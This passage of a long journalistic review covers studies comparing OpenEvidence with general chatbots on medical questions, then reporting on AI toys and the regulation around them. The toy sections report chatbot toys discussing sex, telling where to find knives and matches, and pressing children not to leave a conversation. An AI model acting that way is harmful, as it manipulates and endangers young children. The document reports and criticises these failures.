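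Neither score is a good estimate of how often doctors get wrong answers at work. Their questions don't come with a list of options, and more of them are about treatment (a third) than diagnosis (one in seven).

### Later tests

In June 2026, a team from NYU Langone compared OpenEvidence with three general-purpose models and with UpToDate, an older reference service that has added a chatbot. Their paper in *Nature Medicine* used 500 questions in the style of the licensing exam (MedQA) and 500 tasks from HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians. TechTarget and EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* give the scores:

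| Tool | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT | 94.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude | 90.2% | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate | 88.4% | 61.3% |

OpenEvidence did well on the exam questions but scored ten points below the company's own result. The general models also beat it on 100 real questions from physicians. Twelve clinicians graded those answers without knowing which tool had written them. GPT's large lead on HealthBench deserves some caution because OpenAI created that test.

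Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. Their preprint, co-authored by Jena, used 620 questions that doctors in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence. The graders were 149 physicians matched to the questions by specialty, and they put OpenEvidence ahead on accuracy, usefulness and quality of sources, according to *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a post by the medical AI vendor iatroX. The larger sample and specialist graders are advantages, but the questions came from people who had already chosen OpenEvidence and may have learned what it answers well. If one group of graders scored both sets of questions, it would be clearer whether the questions or the graders explain the opposite results.

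Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 of OpenEvidence's citations and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the cited papers supported the tool's answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found that the tool sometimes misread sources it had cited correctly. The tool performed best where clear guidelines exist. In *Promise or Precaution*, for example, clinicians in six countries asked it about ten common conditions and rated about 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate.

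These tests may already be out of date. In September, OpenEvidence announced new models, including Darwin, which correctly answered all 660 questions on a version of MedQA, TechTarget reported. Three general models scored above 99% on the same questions, so this kind of exam can no longer separate the best systems. The company said Darwin also outscored those three on MedXpertQA, the hard test from the December study. Darwin is a research preview that ordinary users can't access.

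None of this work measures whether patients do better when their doctors use OpenEvidence. Perlo's story pointed to the lack of rigorous studies on that question, and the JAMA study describes use of the tool rather than patients' results. A hospital that is about to link OpenEvidence to its records could find out by switching it on in half its clinics first, then comparing prescribing errors and return visits with those in the other half.

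### How other outlets handled the story

Boing Boing kept most of Perlo's caveats, including the December study and MaineHealth's rule, and said in its first sentence that the 650,000 figure came from the company. But its headline presented the two-thirds figure as fact. Gizmodo credited the 65% figure to NBC without saying it came from the company, which made the number sound independently checked. It quoted the passages on wrong answers, unopened links and fading skills at length, but left out the accuracy study and called the founder, Daniel Nadler, "David."

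Truveta's *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool* (2026), a post by a health-data company with products to sell, gave the most careful attribution, crediting the figures to "company representatives cited by NBC." By October, Stenlund had used the two-thirds figure in a Swedish headline without citing a source.

The Times report in the Miami Herald is more favorable to OpenEvidence than Perlo's. It cites research, including a Mayo Clinic study, that found the answers generally accurate, and it doesn't mention the December result. It covers the business better, quoting Nadler's explanation that the company "treated physicians like consumers" and describing how doctors adopted the app without their employers' knowledge. It attributes the figure of 30 million monthly questions to the company, but states without attribution that more than half of US physicians are regular users. That is a safer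 claim than two-thirds, although "regular" is still undefined.

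## Stories on AI regulation, chatbot harms and the chip contest with China

In December 2025, Perlo and two NBC colleagues, Kevin Collier and Savannah Sellers, reported that some AI toys on sale for the holidays would talk about sex or repeat Chinese government positions. The available record includes no particular story credited to Perlo about an AI law or chips, but the toys story is relevant to both regulation and China.

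An AI toy is usually a plush animal or small robot that records what a child says, sends it over the internet to a language model and speaks the model's reply. Collier, Perlo and Sellers contrasted these products with Furbies, which only seemed to hold a conversation, in *AI toys for kids talk about sex and issue Chinese Communist Party*. A Furby's maker could check every line before selling the toy, but nobody can check everything an AI toy might say, because the language model writes a new reply each time.

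The story combined NBC's own tests with research led by R.J. Cross of the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. Legal Insurrection's *AI Toys From China Talk About Communist Propaganda, Sex, Knives* (2025), a post on a conservative blog, quotes Cross asking NBC, "How much are the kids being experimented on?" The byline lists three names, so it isn't clear who ran NBC's tests.

### What the consumer group found

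PIRG had published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) in November. The researchers bought and talked to four toys: FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear, Curio's Grok, Little Learners' Robot MINI and the Miko 3 robot. Companies market such toys for ages 3 to 12. Some of the four discussed sex in depth or told the researchers where a child could find matches or knives. Two sometimes discouraged the researchers from leaving when they said they had to go. Parental controls were limited or missing.

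The toys also differed in how they listened. One recorded only while someone held down a button. Another waited for a wake word and kept recording for ten seconds after the person stopped speaking. A third listened all the time, which the researchers discovered when it joined their conversation nearby. PIRG worries that scammers can use recordings to clone a child's voice and convince parents that the child has been kidnapped.

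A test of four toys can show that these failures happen, but not how often. Some of the prompts were also unlike anything a small child would say, such as "what is kink?", which a researcher used to get a list of sexual fetishes from Kumma. But PIRG also reported that one toy brought up sexual ideas the researchers had not mentioned. That finding is harder to dismiss, because a child could reach the same material without knowing the words for it.

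According to the PIRG report, emergency rooms in the US treat at least 150,000 toy-related injuries a year among children 14 and under, from ordinary hazards such as small parts and magnets. Nobody has a comparable count of children harmed by talking toys. Cross's word "experimented" fits fairly well, since families are using these toys before anyone has measured their effects.

### The answer about Taiwan

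NBC reported on a plush toy that ranked among the top inexpensive results for "AI toy for kids" on Amazon. When asked whether Taiwan is a country, the toy repeatedly lowered its voice and insisted that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China," according to *Bunnies that switch voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti*, a Santa Clara University commentary that quotes the story. At times the toy also indicated that its makers had programmed it to reflect Chinese Communist Party values.

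The chatbot's answer about Taiwan is much better evidence than its description of its own programming. NBC observed the answer directly, more than once. The description is unreliable because a language model can produce a plausible account of instructions it never received. The toymaker may have written a rule about Taiwan, or it may have used a Chinese model whose training already favored that answer. Asking the underlying model the same question without the toymaker's instructions would help show which explanation is right.

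The plush toy is a small, real example of something close to the hypothetical DeepSeek robot in the paper on embodied AI from three months earlier. However, the toy repeated an official position on a disputed territory, which is not quite the same as an invented fact.

Legal Insurrection turned the finding into a claim that toys made in China "want to brainwash children," and put the replies about sex and knives under the same heading. Political messaging and unsafe replies are separate problems. Kumma, the bear that talked about fetishes, ran on technology from OpenAI, an American company, so keeping out Chinese models would not have prevented its replies. Santa Clara University raised the more practical concern about China that an authoritarian government might get access to data a toy collected for another purpose. That access could matter more to a family than a canned answer about Taiwan.

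### Who is responsible for a toy's replies?

A toymaker usually pays to use a larger company's language model, so each company can blame the other for harms. OpenAI's rules forbid developers to use its models to exploit, endanger or sexualize anyone under 18, and the company said it monitors and enforces them, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). OpenAI does not recommend ChatGPT for young children, but its rules still allow another company to put the same technology inside a teddy bear.

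In a follow-up in March 2026, PIRG found more than 20 toys running on ChatGPT, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Google's stricter rules bar developers from using Gemini in products for under-18s, but Miko's robots and the BubblePal toy used it anyway. PIRG also built simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms, each in under 15 minutes and with very little vetting. This shows that the companies do little checking at the start. They might still notice a toy with thousands of customers, but the toys already on sale suggest that they often don't act.

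Curio said it supports clearer industry standards and independent evaluation, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026). Miko disputed the charge that its robots replace human company. Ritvik Sharma, its senior vice president of growth, said the robot "encourages kids to interact more with their friends," as quoted in The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. But Miko promises "Genuine friendship" on its website and calls the robot a child's "new best friend" in its tagline.

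In December 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,004 parents of children up to age 8. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering one. Only 22% wanted such toys to act as companions, and 56% were explicitly against it, according to Common Sense Media (2026). The nonprofit also assessed toys from Curio, Bondu and Miko and concluded that they create emotional attachment by design. Attachment is one of the five risks for which Perlo and his co-authors found the law seriously lacking in their robot paper.

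### The senators' letter and the Miko data

On December 16, 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to the heads of Mattel, Miko, Curio, FoloToy, Little Learners and Keyi Robot, asking for answers by January 6. Their letter asked eight questions, including whether outsiders had tested the toys, whether any features pressure children to keep talking, and whether parents can switch off all data collection (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, 2025).

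The letter appears to draw on PIRG's work rather than NBC's story, though it came out within days of the story. Its examples are Kumma's sexual replies, the matches and the knives. It leaves out the Taiwan answer, which NBC found itself and many senators would have been glad to use. Congress had also shown some interest already. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had written to the education secretary about the toys earlier in the year, according to Movieguide's *Why These US Senators Issued a Major Warning to Toymakers*. NBC's coverage may have made the letter more urgent, but there is no direct evidence of that.

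The letter was also too sweeping. The senators told every recipient that "your company is pushing them on the youngest children," referring to chatbots that had harmed teenagers. But Mattel, which had a partnership with OpenAI, had announced no AI toy by late November, and OpenAI said the first products would not be for children under 13. The senators also wrote that companies "store and sell" the data they collect. Miko's disclaimer was milder but still concerning. It said the company may share some data with game developers and advertising partners, The National (2025) reported.

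The questions about data were the most productive. Miko had left thousands of its toys' replies to children in a dataset that anyone could open, often with children's names and details of the conversations, according to *Blumenthal and Blackburn demand answers from toy maker for exposing sensitive data*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. The replies were not recordings of children, but they could still reveal what a child had just said. Miko took the dataset down after hearing from the senators, who opened an investigation and sent further letters to FoloToy and Curio.

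Outside Congress, 67 organizations and 42 individuals, including the psychologist Sherry Turkle, wrote to the same six companies. They asked which language models the toys use, how the makers tested them and what happens to the data, according to Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*.

### What rules apply to a talking toy?

US law is much better at regulating what a toy is made of. A children's toy may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead, which a laboratory can measure. In the first half of 2025, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued violation notices for 498 shipments of toys, 65 of them for too much lead. PIRG argues that consumer protection and privacy laws already cover AI toys and that regulators should enforce those laws. It also wants companies to stop designing or marketing the toys as emotional companions.

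A test of what toys say in conversation would make enforcement easier, but it is hard to design. Suppose a toy gives a harmful reply in one exchange out of 1,000. A tester who tries 100 exchanges has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of catching the problem. If 10,000 children each had 20 exchanges a day with that toy, they would get about 200 harmful replies a day. The maker could also switch to a new model overnight, and the tester would have to start again.

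This is a problem for the certification plan in Perlo's paper, which would test a children's toy less strictly than a driverless limousine. That makes sense for physical harm, because a car can injure people far more seriously than a plush toy can. But a toy's conversation probably needs stricter tests than that of most products, since children are the least able to recognize a bad answer.

California's best-known AI law, SB 53, doesn't help much with AI toys. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, which Encode accused OpenAI of undermining, on September 29, 2025. It requires the largest developers of advanced models, with more than half a billion dollars in annual revenue, to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and safety incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law. What to know about SB53*. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the state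 attorney general seek penalties, according to Governor Newsom's office (2025). But The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* explains that "catastrophic" means serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A toy bear that talks to a child about sex falls far below that threshold, and a toymaker that rents its model also isn't a frontier developer.

A separate California bill addresses the problem more directly. State Senator Steve Padilla proposed to stop chatbots from exposing children to sexually explicit material, and the state Senate passed his bill unanimously in late January 2026 and sent it to the Assembly, CapRadio reported. The bill would address Kumma's worst replies, but not the answers about knives and Taiwan or the pressure to keep talking.

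State laws of this kind could also be overridden by Congress. In March 2026, the White House proposed a federal standard that would override state AI rules, after two earlier attempts in Congress had failed, according to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026). The effect on toys would depend on whether Congress exempts laws that protect children.
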